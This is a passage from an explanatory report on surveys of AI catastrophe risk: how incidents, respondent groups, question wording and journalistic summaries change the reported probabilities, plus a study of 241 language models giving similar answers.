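Incidents can also lower expectations of catastrophe, if people think they will lead to precautions. In 2023, some worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates lowered their forecasts because GPT-4 had made policymakers take notice. After the July attack, company heads likewise called for a slowdown. There is little survey evidence of the attack's net effect on opinion, because the latest AI Impacts and LEAP answers on catastrophe predate it. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in early October, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term and 29.1% expected it to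 be bad, according to Playtech. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Cybernews has no earlier round to compare these answers with.

Estimates of harm also depend on who is asked. In the 2022 tournament, specialists in existential risk gave a higher median chance of extinction from AI than AI specialists did, and a far higher one than superforecasters did. In 2022, 36% of surveyed researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

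Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably learned from many of the same texts, including reports of the surveys, and about 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A reader who consults several chatbots may therefore see a consensus that does not exist among people.

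Wording can change the answer within a single survey. In 2023, AI Impacts gave random groups three versions of its extinction question. On the general version, 47% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. A second version counted only disasters caused by human inability to control AI. The general version already includes those disasters, so their probability should be no higher, yet 51% of respondents gave them a chance of at least 10%. The form of the question had a larger effect. The mean chance was 16.2% when people considered extinction or disempowerment by itself, but only 9% when "extremely bad" was one of five outcomes whose probabilities had to add up to 100%.

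Journalists can also introduce small changes when they summarise a forecast. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens this to "this decade", which leaves about four years.

In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked to give their main concern in their own words, according to Portfolio. A researcher could name a different concern and still put the chance of extinction at 10%, if the other harm seemed more immediate.
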